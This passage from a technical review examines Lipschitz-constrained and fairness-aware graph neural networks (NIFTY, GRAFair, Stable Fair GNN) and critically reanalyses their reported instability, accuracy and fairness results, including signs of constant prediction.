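The filter's Lipschitz constant is the largest absolute value of its frequency response H over the eigenvalues of S. Arghal and colleagues state this for a family of norms, but their proof relies on a property that holds in general only for the Euclidean norm.

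Suppose a graph has two connected nodes and S replaces each node's value with the average of both. A shift that both nodes share has eigenvalue 1, and opposite shifts have eigenvalue 0. The filter with h_1 = 0.5 and h_2 = 0.8 multiplies a shared shift by 1.3 and opposite shifts by 0.5, so its Lipschitz constant is 1.3.

The training algorithm takes the graph's eigenvalues and a limit c as input. After each ordinary training step, it replaces every filter that breaks the limit with the nearest permitted one. In the example with c = 1, the nearest permitted filter is (0.35, 0.65).

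The published algorithm uses a shortcut that enforces this limit only approximately. It factors the matrix that turns coefficients into responses as UΣVᵀ, then limits each entry of ΣVᵀh to c. This leaves out the rotation U, which can combine several permitted entries into one larger response. In the two-node example with c = 1, the filter (−0.32, 1.68) satisfies the algorithm's limit but multiplies a shared shift by 1.36. The response can be at most √K times c, so limiting each entry to c/√K would restore the guarantee.

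The limit also applies to each filter separately. A layer with 27 inputs and 16 outputs has 432 filters, and if all of them respond with strength c to the same pattern, the whole layer has a constant of √432 × c, or about 20.8c.

For graphs that change over time, Arghal and colleagues enforce the limit at a random sample of eigenvalues. If

m ≥ (4/a) × (K × ln(12/a) + ln(2/b))

sampled eigenvalues satisfy the limit, then with probability at least 1 − b, at most a share a of all eigenvalues break it. For filters with four coefficients, a = 0.1 and b = 0.01, this requires 978 samples. The guarantee is therefore probabilistic in a different sense from expected robustness, because the probability concerns eigenvalues and not noise draws.

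The experiments compare this constraint with training on noisy data. In one, the network had to find where a signal on a graph had started. The other, which sampled 1,000 eigenvalues between −0.75 and 1.25, had it steer a flock of moving agents. Arghal and colleagues report that an unconstrained network deteriorated quickly as test noise increased. Training on noisy data helped, but less so once the test noise was stronger than the training noise. The constrained network kept its performance under noise and lost little on clean data. Against adversarial noise, it did about as well as a network trained on such attacks. This may be an advantage over NIFTY, whose objective relies on one kind and level of training noise. However, Arghal and colleagues measured task performance, not changes in individual predictions.

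Each projection takes little computation because a filter has few coefficients. Finding all eigenvalues of a graph with 30,000 nodes is slow, but sampling from a range known to contain them makes this unnecessary. For the GCN matrix Â, that range is −1 to 1.

### Joint bounds and Stable Fair GNN

The constraints discussed so far limit each layer separately, so they can be too strict for the network as a whole. For example, limiting each layer's norm to 1 would exclude the harmless pair of matrices from earlier that undo each other, while limiting the norm of their product to 1 would allow it.

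With ReLU between the layers, the norm of the product of the weight matrices is not always a valid bound on the Lipschitz constant. Suppose the first layer turns x into (x, −x) and the second adds the two entries. Without ReLU, the output is always 0, so the norm of the product is 0. With ReLU, the output is the absolute value of x, which has a Lipschitz constant of 1. Requiring nonnegative weights is one way to make the bound valid, because positive and negative terms can then no longer cancel in the product, but it limits the functions the network can represent.

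In *Training Graph Neural Networks Subject to a Tight Lipschitz Constraint*, Juvina and colleagues (2024) enforce a joint bound on how much changes in attributes can alter the output while the edges stay fixed. Their formula shrinks the matrices by a factor of the number of nodes squared. For a layer with 27 inputs and 16 outputs, the full matrix for all 1,000 clients has 432 million entries, and the reduced matrix has 432.

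Training uses a projected subgradient method that updates one layer at a time. Each update takes a step that lowers the loss, then replaces the layer's matrix with the nearest one that keeps the joint bound below the limit while the other layers stay fixed. Juvina and colleagues calculate this projection with an iterative algorithm, so a training step takes more computation than under spectral normalisation.

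Stable Fair GNN, by Chen and colleagues, uses the same general approach to make adversarial fairness methods train more steadily. These methods learn masks that hide sensitive information in the attributes. Training can become erratic because the masks vary as it proceeds and the goals of fairness and accuracy conflict. "Stability" here means steady training, not that a finished model keeps its predictions when someone adds noise to the attributes.

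In their slides, Chen and colleagues contrast the norm of the product of all layers with the looser product of norms. Fixing all layers but one makes a difficult constraint convex, so the nearest permitted matrix is well defined. The method also changes the classification loss to count only losses above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.3, for example, a node with a loss of 0.2 has no influence, while one with a loss of 0.9 does. Chen and colleagues use this to drop nodes that the model overfits in pursuit of fairness.

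They report that their method trained stably on three real-world datasets and had better fairness and utility than other adversarial methods. The Lipschitz limit may also make predictions flip less often under attribute noise, but stable training is not evidence that it does. A method could produce nearly the same network in every run, and that network could still be very sensitive to small changes in a node attribute such as loan amount.

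### What the methods constrain and what they cost

Three ways of limiting a weight matrix affect its stretch factors differently. The second column is for the matrix from the power-iteration example, and the third is for a matrix that already satisfies the limit.

| Method | Factors 6.71 and 2.24 become | Factors 0.8 and 0.3 become |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalisation | 1 and 0.33 | 1 and 0.38 |
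| Projection with limit 1 | 1 and 1 | 0.8 and 0.3 |
| Orthonormalisation, as in GCORN | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |

Spectral normalisation preserves the ratios between the factors by which a weight matrix scales different directions, so weak directions stay weak. It also scales up matrices whose norm is below 1, whereas projection leaves them unchanged. Orthonormalisation prevents the layer from suppressing a direction that contains only noise.

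The training methods compare as follows:

| Method | What it limits | Extra work in training |
|---|---|---|
| NIFTY's normalisation | largest stretch of W_a | two matrix–vector products per layer |
| NIFTY's objective | angle between original and altered representations | encoding two more graphs |
| NoisyGNN | nothing directly | random numbers for one or more layers |
| Lipschitz penalty | size of the bound, without a fixed limit | computing the bound and its gradient |
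| Frequency-response limit | response of each filter | one small projection per filter |
| Joint bound | all constrained layers together | iterative projection for each layer |

A Lipschitz limit on the whole network, including the classifier, still allows almost any set of labels, because dividing all scores by 100 changes no label. The limit affects predictions through the classification loss. Suppose two clients have opposite labels and differ only in one attribute, with values of 0.49 and 0.51. With a Lipschitz constant of 1, their scores can differ by at most 0.02, so the best balanced scores are −0.01 and 0.01, with a loss of 0.69 for each client. An unrestricted network could give them scores of −5 and 5 and reduce the loss to 0.007. Separating these two clients barely reduces the limited network's loss, so training favours boundaries that lie further from most nodes.

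This pressure disappears if the classifier's weights can grow without limit. NIFTY normalises only part of the encoder, so its classifier can produce scores of −5 and 5 from representations that are very close together. Also normalising W_n and the classifier would prevent this with little extra computation, but the network would then fit clients with similar attributes and opposite labels less well, and some of those label differences may be real.

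## What the experiments found and what a low score can hide

NIFTY does not limit the size of the classifier's weights, so only experiments can show whether the classifier's predictions flip less often. Agarwal and colleagues trained five architectures with one-layer encoders on each of the three graphs, with and without NIFTY, and averaged each score over five runs. Besides GCN, GraphSAGE and GIN, they used Infomax, which trains the encoder to agree with a summary of the whole graph, and Jumping Knowledge (JK), which normally combines the outputs of several layers. The table gives each network's instability score without NIFTY, then with it.

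| Architecture | German credit | Recidivism | Credit defaulter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 11.84% → 4.48% | 21.97% → 13.28% | 5.63% → 0.95% |
| GraphSAGE | 6.64% → 1.44% | 41.24% → 25.66% | 38.19% → 2.57% |
| GIN | 4.96% → 1.84% | 24.82% → 19.29% | 21.73% → 2.36% |
| Infomax | 6.80% → 2.32% | 14.69% → 13.03% | 2.67% → 0.53% |
| JK | 6.24% → 1.28% | 13.64% → 11.79% | 4.45% → 0.26% |

The score fell in all 15 comparisons. Every difference is about three standard errors or more, so luck in the five runs is unlikely to explain the results. Agarwal and colleagues report an average improvement of 60.87%, the plain average of the 15 relative reductions. The reductions varied widely between graphs, averaging 88% on Credit defaulter, 70% on German credit and only 25% on Recidivism. Even with NIFTY, noise changed the prediction for one in four defendants when the encoder was GraphSAGE.

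The scores of the plain networks partly agree with the earlier arithmetic on message passing. As predicted, GraphSAGE was far more sensitive than the GCN on Recidivism and Credit defaulter, but on German credit the GCN's predictions flipped more often. The GCN's score fell from 21.97% on the graph with an average of 34 neighbours per node to 11.84% with 44 and 5.63% with 96. This is the expected order, but three graphs that also differ in their attributes and labels are weak evidence.

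### The cost in accuracy

Agarwal and colleagues write that NIFTY improves fairness and stability "without sacrificing predictive performance", but their results contradict this for several models. AUROC fell in 12 of the 15 comparisons, by 2.3 points on average over all 15. The F1 score, the other measure they report, fell in seven comparisons and rose in eight. It combines precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) and recall (the share of actual positives that the model finds).

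The losses were largest on Recidivism, where NIFTY also improved stability least. These are the changes in percentage points:

| Architecture | Instability | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | −8.7 | −5.1 | −8.3 |
| GraphSAGE | −15.6 | +1.1 | +0.5 |
| GIN | −5.5 | +3.0 | +1.1 |
| Infomax | −1.7 | −9.6 | −12.3 |
| JK | −1.9 | −6.9 | −9.4 |

The GCN's AUROC dropped from 86.52% to 81.40% and its F1 from 77.50% to 69.24%. Infomax lost even more accuracy, while its instability fell by less than two points. GraphSAGE and GIN, by contrast, became more stable and slightly more accurate, so greater stability does not bring a consistent change in accuracy. The claim holds for some combinations of architecture and graph, and a user would have to check the combination they intend to deploy.

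### Comparison with RobustGCN and FairGCN

Agarwal and colleagues also compared NIFTY with RobustGCN and with FairGCN, which trains a GCN against a second network that learns to predict the sensitive attribute.

| Graph | Method | Instability | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | NIFTY with a GCN | 4.48% ± 3.23 | 70.32% |
| | RobustGCN | 4.48% ± 1.07 | 71.06% |
| | FairGCN | 7.84% ± 2.20 | 75.21% |
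| Recidivism | NIFTY with a GCN | 13.28% ± 1.62 | 81.40% |
| | RobustGCN | 13.02% ± 6.06 | 87.25% |
| | FairGCN | 24.37% ± 2.33 | 87.55% |
| Credit defaulter | NIFTY with a GCN | 0.95% ± 1.16 | 71.92% |
| | RobustGCN | 1.68% ± 0.83 | 72.98% |
| | FairGCN | 5.73% ± 0.60 | 72.69% |

NIFTY did no better on stability than RobustGCN, although the paper says it outperforms these baselines by a large margin. Their average stability scores are equal on German credit, nearly equal on Recidivism, and only about one standard error apart on Credit defaulter. RobustGCN also had the higher AUROC on all three graphs, by almost six points on Recidivism. NIFTY's advantage was in fairness. On German credit, flipping gender changed 1.12% of its predictions, compared with 7.68% of RobustGCN's.

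Someone who cares only about random noise would therefore have little reason to prefer NIFTY, provided that RobustGCN trains reliably, which it may not. The RobustGCN run in the repository had an instability score of 13.2% and an AUROC of only 62.30%, so its training may have gone badly.

FairGCN's scores are evidence that training for fairness does not also make predictions stable. Its predictions flipped less often than a plain GCN's on the German credit graph, but slightly more often on the other two graphs.

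### Which part of NIFTY reduces flips

To separate the effects of NIFTY's two parts, Agarwal and colleagues trained a GCN on Recidivism with each part alone:

| Version | Instability | AUROC | F1 | Flips when race changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GCN | 21.97% | 86.52% | 77.50% | 9.02% |
| Normalisation alone | 13.69% | 80.02% | 67.51% | 2.61% |
| Objective alone | 13.98% | 84.83% | 76.15% | 1.64% |
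| Both | 13.28% | 81.40% | 69.24% | 0.84% |

Each part alone lowered the score by about eight percentage points. If these gains added up, the full method would score 5.7%. If each part removed the same proportion of the remaining flips as it did alone, the score would be 8.7%. The full method actually scored 13.28%, only 0.4 and 0.7 points better than the two parts alone, and these differences are smaller than the spread between runs.

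Agarwal and colleagues conclude that both parts are necessary for representations that are fair and stable. The results support this for fairness, since combining the parts led to half as many flips under a change of race as the better part alone. For stability, either part alone would have been enough. The training objective alone lowered AUROC by 1.7 points, compared with 6.5 for normalisation alone.

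One possible reason for the overlap is that both parts steady the same predictions and leave those for the same borderline defendants sensitive to noise. Infomax, JK and RobustGCN also scored between 12% and 15% on this graph, which would fit a group of defendants whom most models place close to the dividing line. Checking this would require each defendant's margin. The ablation covers only a GCN, and the two parts might contribute differently on GraphSAGE, whose separate matrices suit NIFTY's normalisation rule better.

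### A classifier that labels everyone positive

Noise never flips the predictions of a classifier that gives every node the same label. Such a classifier is also perfectly fair by every measure in the NIFTY paper, because it treats men and women identically and its predictions stay the same when gender is changed. The F1 score ought to expose it, but on German credit its F1 score is high.

If a share π of the test nodes is positive, a classifier that labels everyone positive has a precision of π and a recall of 1, so its F1 is

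2π / (1 + π)

About 70% of the clients in German credit are good risks, so calling everyone a good risk gives an F1 of 1.4/1.7, or 82.35%. This is higher than the F1 of a plain GCN (80.05%), RobustGCN (78.85%), FairGCN (81.52%) and NIFTY with a GCN (81.98%). In the comparison with RobustGCN and FairGCN, this rule would come first on every measure except AUROC, where it would score 50%. The rise in F1 from 80.05% to 81.98% is therefore poor evidence that NIFTY preserved the GCN's accuracy, particularly as AUROC fell by 3.7 points.

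The repository of Agarwal and colleagues includes a single run of NIFTY with a GCN on German credit, and its results look suspicious. No predictions flipped under noise or a change of gender, and the F1 was 0.8235, exactly the value for labelling everyone positive. But the same output lists a gap of 1.04 percentage points between men and women in the share predicted positive, and a constant classifier would have a gap of zero.

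The F1 score narrows down how many clients the model could have labelled as good risks. F1 equals twice the number of correct positive predictions, divided by the number of positive predictions plus the number of actual positives. On a test set of 175 good and 75 bad risks, it rounds to 0.8235 if the model labels all 250 clients positive. The next highest counts that give the same score are 233 positive predictions with 168 correct (336/408) and 216 with 161 correct. Since the gap between men and women rules out 250, the model must have labelled at least 17 clients as bad risks. Its AUROC of 72.05% also shows that it ranked clients better than chance. The zero score in this run is therefore at least partly real, although a draw that scattered the labels at random would have had few negative labels to move.

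The average results in the paper are further from those of a constant classifier, which gives everyone the same label. With NIFTY, the GCN on German credit still had an average gap of 15 percentage points between men and women, so at least 15% of one group must have received the negative label in a typical run. The gaps for GIN and JK were smaller, at 4.4 and 5.0 points.

High values of λ, the weight of NIFTY's similarity objective, may also lead to near-constant predictions. A model that was losing its ability to tell nodes apart would be expected to show flip rates near zero and worse predictions, but a genuinely stable, less accurate model could show the same results.

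### The scores in the GRAFair paper

Zhang and colleagues tested GRAFair against six alternatives on the same three datasets. FairGNN is the general version of FairGCN. FairVGNN hides attributes linked to the sensitive one and limits the corresponding weights, Graphair learns to alter the graph itself, and FairGT is a graph transformer. The other models use a GCN, and the scores are averages over five runs:

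| Method | German credit | Recidivism | Credit defaulter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GCN | 12.00% ± 1.02 | 21.98% ± 1.64 | 22.66% ± 8.68 |
| FairGNN | 4.00% ± 1.17 | 14.36% ± 1.86 | 15.03% ± 3.46 |
| NIFTY | 0.72% ± 0.76 | 6.99% ± 1.22 | 6.82% ± 1.07 |
| FairVGNN | 17.68% ± 24.72 | 5.67% ± 2.07 | 1.89% ± 1.49 |
| Graphair | 39.28% ± 6.58 | 42.36% ± 0.27 | 38.89% ± 5.78 |
| FairGT | 11.20% ± 3.28 | 47.48% ± 0.33 | 41.18% ± 19.97 |
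| GRAFair | 0.68% ± 0.55 | 3.78% ± 0.38 | 0.94% ± 0.17 |

GRAFair had the lowest average on every graph, though on German credit its lead over NIFTY was far smaller than the spread between runs. High accuracy on clean data did not protect FairGT from noise. Its F1 of 98.04% on Recidivism was the highest in the table for that graph, but noise changed almost half of its predicted labels.

NIFTY's scores are lower than in the original paper on German credit and Recidivism, but about seven times as high on Credit defaulter (6.82% instead of 0.95%). Mixed-up settings may be the cause. Zhang and colleagues list NIFTY's published edge-dropping rate, attribute rate and λ under FairGNN. For NIFTY they list two coefficients, 4 and 0.01, although NIFTY has only one. Swapping the two lists only when writing the paper would not affect the scores, but if they also swapped them in the experiments, the row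 labelled NIFTY does not show how the published method performs.

On Recidivism, the F1 score and both group-fairness gaps in the FairGNN row match the NIFTY paper's FairGCN results to the last digit, including the standard deviations. Independent reruns would almost never produce such a match, so Zhang and colleagues probably copied those figures. But the instability score in the same row is 14.36%, while the NIFTY paper reports 24.37%, so the accuracy and stability figures in one row may not come from the same trained models.

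### Signs of constant prediction in GRAFair

GRAFair's own results on German credit also resemble constant prediction. Its F1 was 80.95% with a standard deviation of 0.00, and a model that labels every node positive gets exactly that F1 when 68% of the test nodes are positive. A variant that does not pass the sensitive attribute to the decoder had an F1 of 78.05%, also with a standard deviation of 0.00, which matches labelling every node positive when 64% are positive. Both shares are plausible for a test split of this dataset.

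The instability scores and the gaps between men and women were small but not zero, so the predictions cannot all have been the same. GRAFair draws representations at random, so one explanation is that Zhang and colleagues computed the F1 score and the other measures on separate draws.

The GraphSAGE version on Credit defaulter is a clearer case. It had no flips under noise or under a change in the sensitive attribute. The gap between age groups in the share predicted positive was 0.13 ± 0.3 points, and the gap among people with a positive label was 0.07 ± 0.16. For five numbers that cannot be negative, the standard deviation can be at most √5, or 2.24, times the average, and it reaches that limit only when four of the five are zero. Allowing for rounding, both standard deviations are at the limit, so the model probably gave everyone the same label in four of the five runs. Its F1 of 87.61%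 is what a model that labelled everyone positive would score if 78% of the test nodes were positive.

A perfect instability score from such a model has no practical value, because the lender could replace the model with a rule that treats every card holder alike.

GRAFair's training objective may help to explain this. One term penalises the encoder for passing on information about the graph, and it is smallest when every node's representation comes from the same distribution. Noise cannot affect such representations, but they also cannot be used to tell clients apart. When Zhang and colleagues removed this term, instability on German credit rose from 0.68% to 16.2%, above the 12.00% of a plain GCN, and F1 fell from 80.95% to 76.74%. The term clearly stabilises predictions, but the German credit results are not enough to tell how much of the effect comes from ignoring noise and how much from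 ignoring the clients' attributes.

Constant prediction is a less likely explanation on Recidivism, where GRAFair's F1 was 92.10%, compared with 77.50% for a plain GCN. With GraphSAGE, the F1 rose from 81.62% to 99.33%. A jump this large on the same data is a reason to check that no information about the test labels leaked into training.

### A 2026 comparison on another version of German credit

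In *Geometrical fairness in graph neural networks*, Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and colleagues (2026) compared new fairness methods with NIFTY and many other models. They did not measure instability, but their results for German credit show how common constant prediction can be. Their graph, which differs from NIFTY's, connects each client to the 10 most similar clients and has 63 attributes per client, with age as the sensitive attribute.

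NIFTY reached an accuracy of 71.20%, an F1 of 83.18% and an AUROC of 50.00%. If 71.2% of the test clients are good risks, labelling everyone positive gives exactly this accuracy and F1. Six other models had the same accuracy and F1, and all seven labelled the same share of each age group positive. Three more models had an accuracy of 28.80% and an F1 of zero, so they must have labelled everyone negative. In total, 10 of the 27 models in the table gave every client the same label.

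The equal-opportunity gaps seem to contradict this reading. This gap is the difference between the age groups in how often a model correctly labels actual good risks. A model that labels everyone a good risk labels all of them correctly in both groups, so its gap should be zero, but all seven models that apparently did this have a gap of 6.40 points.

The value probably comes from an error in the calculation. It is identical for seven very different models and zero for the three that labelled everyone negative. The same pattern appears in the paper's results for a graph of basketball players, where two models that labelled everyone positive both have a gap of 4.97 and those that labelled everyone negative have none. This pattern would appear if the formula measured the share of each whole group that is both a good risk and predicted to be one. For a model that labels everyone positive, that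 formula would return the difference between the age groups' actual shares of good risks.

Pérez-Peralta and colleagues tried 200 settings for each method and kept the one with the highest validation accuracy among those with a gap of less than 20 points between groups. A constant classifier always meets this limit, and on German credit it is also hard to beat on accuracy, since the best graph model reached only 72.80%. The procedure therefore tends to select constant classifiers even when a method can produce better models.

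The main figures come from a single final run on the test set, while the spreads apparently come from an earlier cross-validation, with models trained on different parts of the data. The table gives NIFTY's gap between groups as 0.00 ± 4.59. These two numbers cannot come from the same set of runs, because gaps are never negative, so an average of zero would require every gap to be zero. Some of the cross-validation models must therefore have given different clients different labels. The table shows that NIFTY can produce a model that gives every client in this graph the same label, but not how often this happens.

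Pérez-Peralta and colleagues suggest that the problem is inherent to the dataset, perhaps because the graph is artificial. However, XGBoost, a method based on decision trees that ignores the edges, reached an accuracy of 77.20% and an AUROC of 80.10% on the same clients, so the attributes do contain useful information. The graph, the training and the selection rule are therefore more likely causes than a lack of signal. NIFTY also avoided collapse on two samples from a Slovak social network, with AUROCs of about 76%.

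### What to read alongside the score

The share of nodes that receive each label, before and after noise, is the most direct check for constant prediction. It also limits how high the instability score can be. If a share m of the nodes has the less common label before noise and m′ has that label afterwards, at most m + m′ of the labels can have flipped. If the noise had erased all connection between the old and new labels, the expected share of flips would be

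m(1 − m′) + m′(1 − m)

When the noise leaves the overall shares unchanged, this gives:

| Share with the less common label | Highest possible score | Score if new labels were unrelated to old ones |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 10% | 9.5% |
| 20% | 40% | 32.0% |
| 50% | 100% | 50.0% |

A score of 2% is excellent for a model that approves half its applicants, but for a model that rejects only 1% of them, it could mean that the noise determines who is rejected. Dividing the measured score by the value in the last column makes the two models comparable. A result near 0 means that the noise left the labels almost unchanged, and a result near 1 means that the new labels match the old ones no better than chance. The ratio is undefined for a constant classifier, which is better than giving that classifier a perfect score.

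AUROC can reveal that a model gives every node the same score, but it can miss a model that gives every node the same label. In the comparison by Pérez-Peralta and colleagues, logistic regression had an AUROC of 77.09% on German credit because it ranked the clients well, yet it labelled them all positive because their scores were all above the classification threshold. Such a model may only need a different threshold, and its instability score could then be much higher. Accuracy and F1 are informative only when compared with those of a constant classifier on the same test set.

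A score's margin, its distance from the dividing line, shows how easily noise can change the label. Suppose two models approve every client. In the first, every client's score is three standard deviations of the noise above the line, and in the second it is half a standard deviation above. On clean data, the two models have identical labels, accuracy and fairness gaps. If the noise is normally distributed, the expected instability score is 0.1% for the first and 31% for the second.

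FairVGNN may have resembled the second model on German credit, where its score was 17.68% ± 24.72. Its F1 was 82.45% with a standard deviation of only 0.17, and its gap between men and women averaged 1.44 points, so on clean data it probably labelled almost everyone positive in most runs. If the node scores were just above the decision threshold in some runs and well above it in others, noise would flip a large share of the labels in the first group of runs and almost none in the second. A histogram of the margins, each divided by the standard deviation that noise causes in that node's score, would show whether this happened.

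The FairVGNN result also shows why the scores of individual runs are worth listing. One run with 62% flips and four with about 7% would produce almost exactly this average and spread, as would other combinations, so the average of 17.68% might not be close to any of the five models' scores. GRAFair with a different encoder, Cheb, had an instability score of 1.60% ± 3.58 on German credit. That spread is √5 times the average, so four of the runs had no flips and the fifth had 8%. A bank that trains and deploys one model needs to test that model, because it could be like the first four or like the fifth.
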